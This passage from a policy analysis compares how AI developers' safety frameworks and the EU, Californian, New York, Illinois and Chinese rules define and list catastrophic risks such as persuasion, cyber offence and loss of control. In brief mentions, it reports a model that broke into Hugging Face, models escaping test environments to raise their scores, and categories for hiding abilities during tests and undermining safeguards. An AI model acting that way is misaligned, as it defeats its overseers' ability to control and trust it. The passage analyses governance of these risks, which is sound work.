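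This is better evidence than the other two histories provide. Vaughan and the 9/11 Commission both started from a disaster and worked back, so they cannot show how many divided organisations do well. The supervisors compared firms that had done badly with firms that had done better. But they looked at only eleven firms, relied mainly on discussions with them, and finished before the crisis had ended. They claimed only that certain practices "may be associated with" better results. Separate departments were also not the only cause of poor results, since some firms deliberately kept large holdings whose risks they did not understand. For AI, audits of the developers' own frameworks can test the effects of division more directly.

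The problem of linked risks does carry over to AI. The figure of 27 in a thousand for the invented plot rests on the assumption that success in one part has no effect on the others. But the same model helps with all three parts, and a group that gets around its safeguards once may get help with everything. In the extreme case, where the parts succeed or fail together, the chance of completing the whole plan equals the chance of completing any single part. That is three in ten, about eleven times the original figure, and the three teams' separate results would be the same in either case.

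A bank can express its exposures in money and total them, but AI developers have no common unit for a biology result and a cyber result. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most estimates of these risks are qualitative and that the numerical ones often rest on expert opinion. A single committee can compare the results but can't total them.

### The all-hazards approach

Emergency planners in the United States instead use the *all-hazards approach*, identifying the tasks that many kinds of disaster have in common and planning those tasks once. Floods, wildfires and chemical spills can all force a town to evacuate people and open shelters. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021) recommends putting such tasks in a single base plan and making clear who is responsible for the major ones. Whoever is responsible for evacuation keeps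 that job whether the cause is a burst dam or a toxic cloud.

Emergency planners also use specialists. FEMA's guide lists nineteen possible annexes for particular threats, including cyber incidents, terrorism, biological and radiological incidents, and the accidental release of lethal chemical agents. Hazards differ in how fast they arrive and how large an area they affect, and some, such as radiological emergencies, have their own regulations. The main difference from the AI companies' approach is that planners attach the specialist material to a common plan, which applies even to a disaster that has no annex.

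The list of annexes can still have gaps. FEMA added terrorism to an earlier version of its guide only after the Oklahoma City bombing, according to Domestic Preparedness, and that version had no section on people with special needs. A town that followed the guide would at least have had an evacuation plan for an emergency that wasn't listed.

AI developers already do a little of this. OpenAI's alerts about likely security breaches go to several teams at once, whatever the subject. Limiting access to a model and pausing it are also general-purpose responses, like evacuation and shelter, and a company could plan them without knowing which kind of harm will come first.

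The approach is less useful before a release. A town can prepare an evacuation without knowing how likely a flood is, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the model makes a harm more likely, which depends on the details of the harm. Planners also know from long experience which tasks recur across disasters, while AI developers have no such record for the catastrophes they worry about.

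### What integration costs

Joint work takes up the time of the experts it depends on. After September 2001, American agencies put great effort into working together, and by 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that four separate units were analysing terrorism while the FBI was building its own capacity. There weren't enough experienced analysts for all of them. The White House national security staff had grown by half, but day-to-day meetings left it less time for longer-term policy. Officials circulated almost every reported threat, however doubtful, and some reports reached the president.

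Vaughan describes something similar at NASA. In the 1960s its engineers did most of the technical work themselves. When the agency later contracted out more of it, it needed many new rules to coordinate the contractors, and many engineers took on oversight and a lot of paperwork, which took them away from the hands-on work that had kept them close to the technology. Similarly, a biosecurity specialist at an AI company who spends a day each week in cross-domain meetings loses a day of testing.

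A central unit may also lack the power to do its job. The director of central intelligence was supposed to manage the whole intelligence community, run the CIA and brief the president. No recent holder of the post had done all three well, and management of the community usually suffered. The government also gave a new centre primary responsibility for analysing terrorist threats, but barred it from overseeing or directing operations.

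The Commission therefore proposed a National Counterterrorism Center whose head would have a say in choosing the leaders of other agencies' counterterrorism units and would help to develop the president's counterterrorism budget. It said the plan's most serious disadvantage was that it could concentrate too much power in one place. The agencies would still carry out the operations that the centre planned. The Commission modelled this arrangement on the armed forces, where each service trains and equips its own people, then assigns them to joint commanders who run operations. The centre did not yet exist, so the Commission's chapter is stronger evidence that weak coordinators fail than that strong ones succeed.

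A cross-domain unit inside an AI developer would face the same choice on a smaller scale. If it can only ask the subject teams for their results, it will depend on them much as NASA's reviewers depended on the booster group. If it can run its own tests and delay a release, it will need its own biologists and security specialists, and the company will probably have to take them from the subject teams.

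## How do categories get added to or dropped from developers' frameworks?

Developers choose which risk domains their voluntary frameworks cover, and they can change them without anyone else's approval. Each change determines which subjects get specialists, tests and thresholds. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is the clearest example of a category being added and dropped, because the company has published three documents that each treat it differently.

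### Persuasion as a tracked category

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy. The category covered the ability to convince people to change their beliefs or act on them through written content or conversation. OpenAI's main concern was that models could make strong persuasion easy to produce. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a long talk with a single voter, whereas a model can produce anything up to its own level of skill with almost no effort. OpenAI therefore graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match.

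| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing, or a conversation with a random person | Like hiring a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | As persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a whole country | Could dramatically affect elections |
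| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Could help to control states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy |

OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories. GPT-4o's text was no more persuasive than human writing overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

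OpenAI described the four categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably foresee, and promised to keep checking whether it needed to add another. It also acknowledged that the categories were likely to interact, and that it had grouped some risks together for efficiency and to keep the list short.

### The removal in April 2025

OpenAI replaced the beta sixteen months later. The new version required a tracked risk to meet five criteria, which were that it be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but didn't say which it failed.

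Severity is the hardest criterion for persuasion to meet. OpenAI measures it by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a manipulated election can do great harm without causing much of any of these. A disinformation campaign could lead to a massacre or a financial panic, but only through the choices of many people, which also makes it harder to identify the causal path that the plausibility criterion requires.

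Persuasion does better on the other three criteria. OpenAI already had tests for it, although the measurability criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and measuring a shift in opinion after reading one article falls well short of that. The "net new" criterion is easier to meet than its name suggests, because a harm counts as new if nobody could have caused it in 2021 on the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker. OpenAI's worry in 2023 was cheap persuasion on a large scale, so persuasion seems to pass. It may or may not meet the last criterion, since propaganda often works slowly and people can change their minds again, but a country can't easily rerun an election.

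OpenAI could therefore defend removing persuasion under its own criteria, mainly on severity. It said Meta's Frontier AI Framework had helped inspire those criteria. Meta required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable, and OpenAI added that it must be measurable. Meta had used its test to select only two domains, so it isn't surprising that a similar test left less room for persuasion.

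OpenAI didn't move persuasion to its Research Categories either, though these can include abilities that don't meet the criteria. It did move nuclear and radiological weapons there, along with the parts of model autonomy other than self-improvement. The same revision added the first separate entries for hiding abilities during tests and for undermining safeguards.

Parts of the old persuasion category survive under other headings. In 2023, OpenAI tested deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) as part of persuasion. The 2025 version puts social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under the undermining of safeguards. Both entries are about a model acting by itself. The framework no longer covers a person who uses a model to deceive other people, as the small group does in the invented three-part plot.

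OpenAI also argued that persuasion needs different remedies, writing that many of the problems call for solutions at the level of systems or society. It pointed to its role in C2PA, a group that develops technical standards for recording where digital content came from. It had also worked with lawmakers on Florida and California bills about the origin of AI-generated content. The argument is sensible because, although a tester can measure how convincing a single message is, an influence operation may consist of thousands of messages from fake accounts, and its pattern becomes visible only once it is running.

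In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper on his site Future of Being Human, Andrew Maynard replies that OpenAI's other measures are real but discretionary, with no published thresholds, no responses fixed in advance and no public record of how they have changed. The last point is overstated, because OpenAI publishes dated versions of the Model Spec. But unlike the 2023 scale, the Model Spec doesn't set a level of persuasive ability at which the company would hold a model back.

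OpenAI also publishes regular reports on its investigations of malicious users. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, counts these reports among the company's strengths and credits it with comparatively broad risk assessment. The reports cover campaigns that OpenAI has already caught. They can't show whether a new model would make the next campaign much more effective, which pre-release tests are meant to determine.

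### The return in May 2026

OpenAI brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation" in its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI defines this as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion or weaken democracy. The 2023 category was broader and also covered ordinary scams.

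The new document has three capability tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory because the field is young, and says the tier may change substantially. Yet it had published a four-level scale for persuasion more than two years earlier, which it doesn't mention. It may have decided that the old levels were unusable, since it called them speculative at the time.

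OpenAI decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable by reviewing the tiers for each category and adding a safety margin. Harmful manipulation has no tiers to compare the model with. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm in the other three categories, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation.

Maynard finds little evidence that manipulation suddenly became more likely in the year after OpenAI dropped persuasion. In his view, regulators had started to influence the list. OpenAI describes the four categories as the result of its own analysis, which takes legal requirements into account. The European Union lists the same four in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). This supports Maynard's explanation, though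 it doesn't mean that OpenAI disagreed with the regulators, since a company can think a risk is real and still not want to put it in a framework that could stop a release.

### Different choices at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, leading to harm on a severe scale. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind for adding both harmful manipulation and misalignment.

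OpenAI and DeepMind both reserve their frameworks for severe harm, but they apply that requirement at different points. OpenAI decided that persuasion as a whole couldn't meet its definition of severe harm and removed the category. DeepMind kept the category and wrote severity into the threshold, so a model that is merely good at writing advertisements doesn't reach it. DeepMind's approach places little burden on the company while models remain below the threshold, and it requires the company to keep checking for the risk. It also requires testers to judge when a change in belief would lead to severe harm, which OpenAI seems to have thought they couldn't do reliably.

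DeepMind may have been responding to regulators as well. The final version of the EU's Code of Practice came out in July 2025, two months before DeepMind's update, and already included harmful manipulation. No public evidence shows whether the Code prompted the change, so DeepMind isn't a reliable example of a company that added the category unprompted.

Anthropic has never had a threshold for persuasion. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, it recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said it did not yet understand the ability well enough to include it in its commitments. OpenAI, by contrast, later claimed that the risk belonged outside its framework.

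Cyber has had an uncertain place in Anthropic's policy from the start. The first version, from September 2023, listed cyberattacks and biological weapons as areas where AI models might one day become the main source of national security risk. The October 2024 version listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate. Anthropic said it would consult experts, run tests before or after release and consider giving some users earlier access than others, but it set no threshold that would require particular safeguards. In February 2026 it released version 3.0, a general rewrite (Sofi 2026, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*). The July 2026 version still has no cyber threshold.

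OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a cyber threshold. An Anthropic model with the same test results would not cross any cyber threshold in that company's safety framework. Anthropic might still hold the model back, but it hasn't committed in the framework to any particular response to a cyber result.

Anthropic says in its policy that it did not design the document to be comprehensive, so the company may be working on risks that the policy doesn't list. For example, Sofi describes an Anthropic job advertisement for a policy manager who would design evaluations for chemical weapons and explosives, and handle a rapid response when suspicious queries escalate. The policy has no separate threshold for explosives. Outsiders therefore can't easily treat a missing category as evidence of neglect. They also can't easily check whether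 the work on unlisted risks is adequate, because Anthropic hasn't said what result would make it act.

### Why one company keeps two frameworks

According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a compliance framework to meet that law, and OpenAI also uses its compliance framework as the public summary of the document it prepares under the EU's Code of Practice.

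OpenAI gives several reasons for keeping its compliance framework separate from its Preparedness Framework. The compliance framework is designed to meet baseline legal requirements, whereas the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own way of managing the most serious risks and can go beyond what the law requires. The Preparedness Framework may also define catastrophic risk differently, and it doesn't depend on legal thresholds for the amount of computing power used to train a model.

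OpenAI's compliance framework shares much of its content with its Preparedness Framework. In cyber and CBRN, the top two tiers of the compliance framework closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds, often word for word. OpenAI has added a lower tier for models that offer little more help than public sources. The frameworks differ more on harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out, and loss of control, which it covers only in part.

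Anthropic's two documents differ most on cyber risk. The Responsible Scaling Policy lists no levels for it, but the compliance framework, published in December 2025 to meet California's law, covers cyber offence along with CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and includes tiers for assessing models. Anthropic described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy on best practice, which could go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them.

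A company with both a voluntary framework and a legal document can try a new kind of threshold in the framework without reopening a text that regulators rely on. But it may face a penalty for breaking a promise in the legal document, so it has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary framework, where it can change or drop them later. This may be a good trade if companies would otherwise make no ambitious promises. It also means that the list with the stricter tests can be the easier one to change.

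OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, after the early findings on Astra and the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the old text no longer fitted the systems it was building. The rewrite could change the five criteria, the Tracked Categories or both. It is unconfirmed whether the new version has come out.

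The reasons for the rewrite also show how incidents affect these frameworks. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. An incident draws attention to the risk that caused it, but it gives a company no particular reason to reconsider persuasion, which played no part in either event.

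More laws will widen the gap between the two kinds of document, or at least make it easier to see. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Tam reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors checking legal compliance will probably spend most of their time on the compliance framework. Outsiders may then scrutinize a category with no tiers more closely than the thresholds that decide a company's releases.

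### Maynard's four filters

Maynard compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identifies four filters that determine which risks tend to stay in companies' voluntary frameworks: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He uses the term *safety differential* for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it. Acute risks that can be quantified appear in both the voluntary frameworks and the compliance documents. Risks that are harder to quantify, such as harmful manipulation, appear where the law requires companies to disclose them but are missing from most voluntary frameworks.

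Anthropic's AI model Fable 5 produced the first version of Maynard's paper over two days of feedback from him, and he then spent three days rewriting it line by line. In *Publish or Perish*, on the same site, he says he corrected the substance in places but left the model's ideas and analysis largely intact. Anthropic is one of the four companies the paper compares, which is a reason to check its account against the companies' own documents. The account matches those documents on the main facts about persuasion at OpenAI. The paper is a preprint, and its filters are Maynard's interpretation of a public record that doesn't show what the companies discussed in private.

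Measurability explains some of OpenAI's decisions better than others. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its Research Categories after concluding that it couldn't fully study them outside a classified setting, and it kept most of model autonomy out of its Tracked Categories because the threat models weren't mature enough. Measurability doesn't explain the removal of persuasion as well, because OpenAI had a scale for that risk and had used it to rate GPT-4o. OpenAI also kept AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category, although testers would struggle to show that a model has the same effect as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant.

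A developer can also include a hard-to-measure risk in its framework but test only a narrower behavior that it can measure. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, set a limit for loss of control using MASK, a test of how often a model lies under pressure. A model could pass if it lied less than half the time. The test gives a clear number, but a model that usually tells the truth could still escape human control.

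Severity is the best supported of the four filters, because OpenAI gave it as a reason. When it removed persuasion, it said its framework covers only risks that meet its specific definition of severe harm. The severity filter may also explain why most frameworks have never included some risks that can affect huge numbers of people without killing anyone. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without a person's consent receive less emphasis because the frameworks concentrate on a subset of domains.

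But severity alone doesn't keep a risk on the list. OpenAI said nuclear risks were likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, yet it moved both out of its Tracked Categories. DeepMind's framework also concerns severe harm, and it includes manipulation. Whether a category is included depends on how a company defines severe harm and whether it applies that definition to the whole category or to a threshold within it.

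Evidence for auditability as a separate filter is harder to find. If companies favoured risks that outsiders could check, the surviving categories should be easier to audit than the dropped ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outside assessment of whether companies follow their frameworks is limited in general, partly because no standard external audits exist. Risks that are easy to audit also tend to be easy to measure, so most cases that fit an auditability filter also fit a measurability filter. Nuclear weapons fit both, since secrecy keeps companies from running the tests and most outsiders from checking them.

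Competition mostly affects how strict the safeguards are for categories already in these frameworks. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. OpenAI, for example, allows itself to adjust safeguards in a Tracked Category if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protection, but only if it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.

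Competition could have played a part in OpenAI's removal of persuasion. A company can train a model to refuse questions about making a pathogen, but it can't easily stop a useful writing assistant from being persuasive. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not have sold a model that still scored high after safeguards. Nobody has published evidence that this was OpenAI's motive. OpenAI also kept cyber on its list, and in August 2026 it interrupted the training of its most advanced models because of that category, while its rivals were free to continue. If competition usually decided which categories survived, cyber would have been an obvious one to drop.

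OpenAI's explanation suggests that a category's inclusion may also depend on whether the company thinks it can deal with the risk before release, which isn't one of Maynard's four filters. Tests and safeguards before release suit a model that helps someone make a weapon, because the company can limit the model's answers. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release suits influence operations better. This would explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework even though it could measure it, and why it did not treat persuasion as a research problem.

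NVIDIA's list of risks, which Maynard didn't include, provides a small test of the filters because it contains unlawful discrimination. Discrimination rarely causes sudden mass casualties, so severity alone would have kept it out. But statisticians have well-established ways to measure it, and a company that mainly sells chips may lose less than OpenAI would by listing an extra risk. A single exception can't refute a claim about which risks tend to survive. A proper test would apply the filters to all twelve frameworks in METR's survey, with two people scoring each risk independently.

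The safety differential compares only lists of category names, and two companies with the same list may do very different amounts of work. OpenAI narrowed its differential in May 2026 by naming harmful manipulation, but didn't add a threshold or a test that a model must pass before release. DeepMind's differential for manipulation is small because its framework has a threshold for it. A fair comparison would also record whether each category has thresholds, tests and a named owner.

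Maynard writes that manipulation is now "named, owned and reported on" at OpenAI. OpenAI has named manipulation and described its approach to it, but ownership is less clear because neither the compliance framework nor OpenAI's statement about its subject leaders names anyone responsible for it.

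## Do laws list specific harm pathways or define harm by its size?

California, New York and Illinois define harm by both its size and its pathway. Their laws cover a risk only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and only if the harm would come about in one of three listed ways. The European Union sets no numerical threshold. Its AI Act defines the risks in scope broadly, and an accompanying code of practice names four risks that companies must always assess and sets out a procedure for finding others.

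A company can drop a category from its voluntary framework at any time, as OpenAI did with persuasion in 2025, but it can't change a statute. The legal definitions therefore set the minimum that a developer has to look for, and the developer decides whether anyone assesses harms outside them.

### The European definition and its four named risks

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a *systemic risk* must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model and supply others.

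This definition is broad enough that a model causing mass privacy violations could meet it even if nobody was physically hurt. But a tester working only from Article 3(65) wouldn't know what to test, because it specifies no death toll, sum of money or type of attack.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more specific. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary guidance on how developers can meet their obligations under the Act. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, none of which has a casualty figure:

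- enabling attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials;
- enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks";
- humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list candidates under the same five headings as the Act, from public health to society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, threats to critical infrastructure, harm to public mental health, concentration of power and sexual images made without a person's consent. Signatories then analyse the nature and sources of each candidate and decide which ones are systemic.

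A candidate risk must have the three essential features in Article 3(65). Six other features can strengthen the case, including speed, irreversibility and whether the risk can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions. That last feature is the closest the Code comes to recognising a cross-domain chain. The Code treats a chain as a reason to take a risk more seriously, but doesn't require anyone to assess combinations of the four named risks.

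A company that identifies a new risk must write scenarios for it, run evaluations, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable, just as it must for a named risk. This requirement gives the procedure some force, but it also gives companies a reason not to identify new risks. The AI Office provides a partial check because it receives each signatory's full framework. Signatories must also take account of relevant information from the Office and its Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, so officials could draw attention to a neglected risk without rewriting the Code.

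### Has any provider declared a fifth risk?

There is no confirmed case of a provider declaring a risk outside the Code's four, but there is little public evidence. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its public summary for the Code, lists only those four. It describes structured processes for identifying risks, but doesn't show which other candidates the company considered or why it rejected them.

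OpenAI may have searched properly and found that nothing else met the EU's test. The test requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced models, which excludes many harms that older models could cause just as well. Or OpenAI may have stopped at the four risks it had to include. A published list of rejected candidates, with a reason for each, would help outsiders judge which explanation is right.

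Other providers could have declared a fifth risk to the AI Office without the public knowing, because the Act's confidentiality rules protect what they submit. Public comparisons have mostly had to use other documents. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers against the Code's identification procedure. It listed frameworks for only five of them, and for Anthropic and OpenAI it used their voluntary safety frameworks. A company can name an unusual risk in such a document without declaring it under the Code. For example, NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination, but that doesn't show the Code's procedure led it to do so.

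### Three states with the same definition

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive of AI laws, starts with size. A model must be able to contribute materially to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

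- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it meets the size test and has one of the listed causes. A chemical attack that could injure at most ten people doesn't qualify, however much the model helped, and neither does a disaster that could kill thousands but has an unlisted cause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the size test and the causes in a single list, which makes it look as though each would be enough alone. It also gives the casualty figure as "50 or more", but the statute requires more than 50.

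The requirement that the model act without meaningful supervision applies to cyberattacks too. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write malicious software, directs every stage of an attack on a hospital network, and causes 60 deaths. The attack meets the size test but not the cause test, unless the model also escaped someone's control. The same attack would be covered if the model had carried it out alone. But under the EU's Code, cyber offence includes making large attacks much easier for malicious people, so a signatory has to assess both versions.

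California's definition excludes some risks, including those from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot already gives the same answer, which limits risk creep.

New York has adopted the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, but wrote in an accompanying memorandum that the act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The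 compromise amendments, which take effect on 1 January 2027, replace much of the text with California's wording but keep several of New York's own provisions.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and the same three causes and exclusions. It adds that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage to property. Without this clause, a scandal that cut a company's stock market value by $1 billion might have met the size test.

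Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which repeats the figures, causes and exclusions. Its main innovation is annual independent audits, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company can therefore use one definition of catastrophic risk in all three states. But anything California's lawmakers left out is also missing from the other two laws.

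The laws treat reporting after an incident differently from assessment before one. Their scope depends more on the cause of a harm than on its size. In all three states, a developer must report a loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury, but may not have to report 60 deaths from a cause that isn't on the laws' list.

### Four events under the different texts

The table below applies the definitions to four invented events. The laws concern risks, so a developer's duty would arise before the event and only if the risk was foreseeable. The three states share a column because their definitions are the same.

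| Event | State size test | State cause test | Covered in the three states? | Covered by the EU's AI Act and Code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical attack aided by a model kills 60 people | Met, more than 50 deaths | Met if the model gave "expert-level assistance" with the weapon or its release | Yes | Yes, the Code names risks of "enabling" chemical attacks |
| People plan a conventional bombing with a model's help and kill 60 | Met, more than 50 deaths | Not met, as the weapon isn't listed and people directed the attack | No | Not named, but a signatory could identify it as a risk to "public security" |
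| An unsupervised agent steals $1.2 billion | Met, more than $1 billion in "loss of" property | Met, as the conduct would be "theft" if a human did it | Yes | Depends on how the agent did it; cyber offence or loss of control could apply |
| A campaign to manipulate an election causes no deaths | Not met | Not met | No | Yes, as harmful manipulation that could "undermine democratic processes" |

The chemical attack is the simplest case, but whether a law covers it still depends on how much the model helped. If the attackers relied on their own chemist and asked the model only to translate shipping documents, the model's help would probably not count as expert-level assistance with the weapon. A prosecutor or regulator might also have to decide whether the attackers could have found the same information in a library.

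The bombing kills the same number of people, yet the state laws don't cover it because explosives aren't on the list of weapons and the model didn't act without supervision or escape anyone's control. Ordinary criminal law still applies to the bombers, and New York's Act states that its duties don't replace those under other laws. But none of the three states requires the developer to assess this risk before releasing the model.

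Under the Code, whether the bombing counts as a systemic risk depends on the company's own judgement. The list of possible sources of systemic risk includes abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "and other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". A company could read this as including explosives, or argue that "other such" refers only to weapons of comparable destructive power. It would then have to decide whether the risk was specific to the most advanced models. If a model from two years earlier could have given the same help, the company could conclude that the risk isn't systemic.

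Whether the state laws cover the theft depends on how much the agent did by itself. If a thief had directed it step by step, the model would have acted under meaningful supervision, and the $1.2 billion loss would fall outside the laws. It is less clear whether the laws would apply if someone gave the agent a one-line instruction to steal and then left it alone. The loss must also come from a single incident. A thousand thefts of $1.2 million over a year would add up to the same sum, but a developer could argue that they were separate incidents.

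Under the Code, theft by an AI agent could count as cyber offence if the agent hacked banks on a large scale. It would count as loss of control if the agent's operators could no longer direct it or shut it down. If the agent did what its owner wanted and tricked one company into making a payment, the theft might fit neither category, although the Code mentions economic security among its examples of wider risks.

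The manipulation campaign fails both tests in the three states. Even if it led to riots that killed 60 people, persuasion by the model wouldn't be one of the listed causes. The EU's Code covers the campaign without requiring any deaths, because the Code lists manipulation itself as a harm.

A law that used only the size test would cover the chemical attack, the bombing and the theft, but not the manipulated election. The Code's four named risks cover the election and the chemical attack, but not the bombing. A law that required a risk to either meet the size test or match one of the Code's descriptions would cover all four events. The states require a risk to meet the size test and also appear on a shorter list, so their laws cover only two of the four events.

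The invented three-part plot would meet the size test if it killed more than 50 people, but it might not match any cause on the states' list. People directed the break-in and the deception, and the model's help with the material might have fallen short of "expert-level assistance" with a chemical weapon. OpenAI's thresholds leave the plot out for much the same reason.

### China's framework

China takes a different approach to classification. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework aims to build agreement on good practice and isn't a statute with penalties.

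The preface warns of new risks that are disruptive, "cross-domain" (*kuayuxing* in Chinese) and global. It describes AI making cyberattacks larger, more automated and more intelligent, and risks spreading beyond cyberspace as AI becomes more closely connected to the physical world. It also raises the possibility of self-improving AI systems developing in ways that people can't predict or control.

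The framework sorts risks by whether they arise in the technology itself, its use, or its wider effects on society, and the same event can appear in more than one category. Under the technology, the committee describes models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. It also discusses models attacking systems by themselves under uses that threaten cybersecurity, so a reader who started with either subject would find the link between a misbehaving model and a cyberattack.

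The section on AI-controlled machines includes a chain of failures, in which one faulty unit in a group of drones, warehouse robots or connected vehicles can make others fail until the whole group is out of order. The chain crosses domains in the sense that a software fault causes physical harm, but it doesn't combine separate kinds of expertise as the three-part plot does.

The committee's principles call for grading risks by factors such as how capable the AI is, how widely people use it and in what setting, then matching the response to the grade. This suits the oversight of products in use but, unlike the American definitions, doesn't give a yes-or-no answer for a single event. The principles also say that developers, service providers and users should each have clear responsibilities. That would help divide tasks between organisations, but it doesn't settle who inside a developer should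 assess a risk that spans more than one subject.

### The case for a closed list

Hochul's complaint about specificity is the clearest argument for a list. A company can't reliably obey a law if it doesn't know which harms the law covers, and these laws carry penalties. Under New York's Act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and within 15 days in California. Staff deciding quickly whether an event counts will find it easier to check three causes than to trace every way a model might have contributed to a disaster.

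A list also keeps the law from covering harms that other authorities already handle. Suppose an engineer uses a model for calculations on a bridge, and the bridge collapses and kills 60 people. Under a law that defines harm only by its size, the developer might have to foresee accidents like this in construction, medicine, aviation and every other industry that uses its model. Building inspectors and professional bodies are better placed to prevent them. The three causes listed in the states' laws exclude the collapse unless the model escaped control or acted without supervision in a way that would be a crime.

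All three laws require large developers to define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and developers need to be able to test for those capabilities. A biology team can test whether a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen. Deaths are easy to count after an event, but no team can test beforehand whether a model will cause more than 50, because that depends on who uses the model, what they want and whether anyone stops them.

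The list gives less certainty than it appears to, because "expert-level", "meaningful" and "materially contribute" all require judgement, and a court may interpret them differently from a developer's lawyers. The choice between a list and a size test is partly a choice between arguing over whether an event fits the description and arguing over whether the developer could have foreseen the harm.

### The case for defining harm by its size

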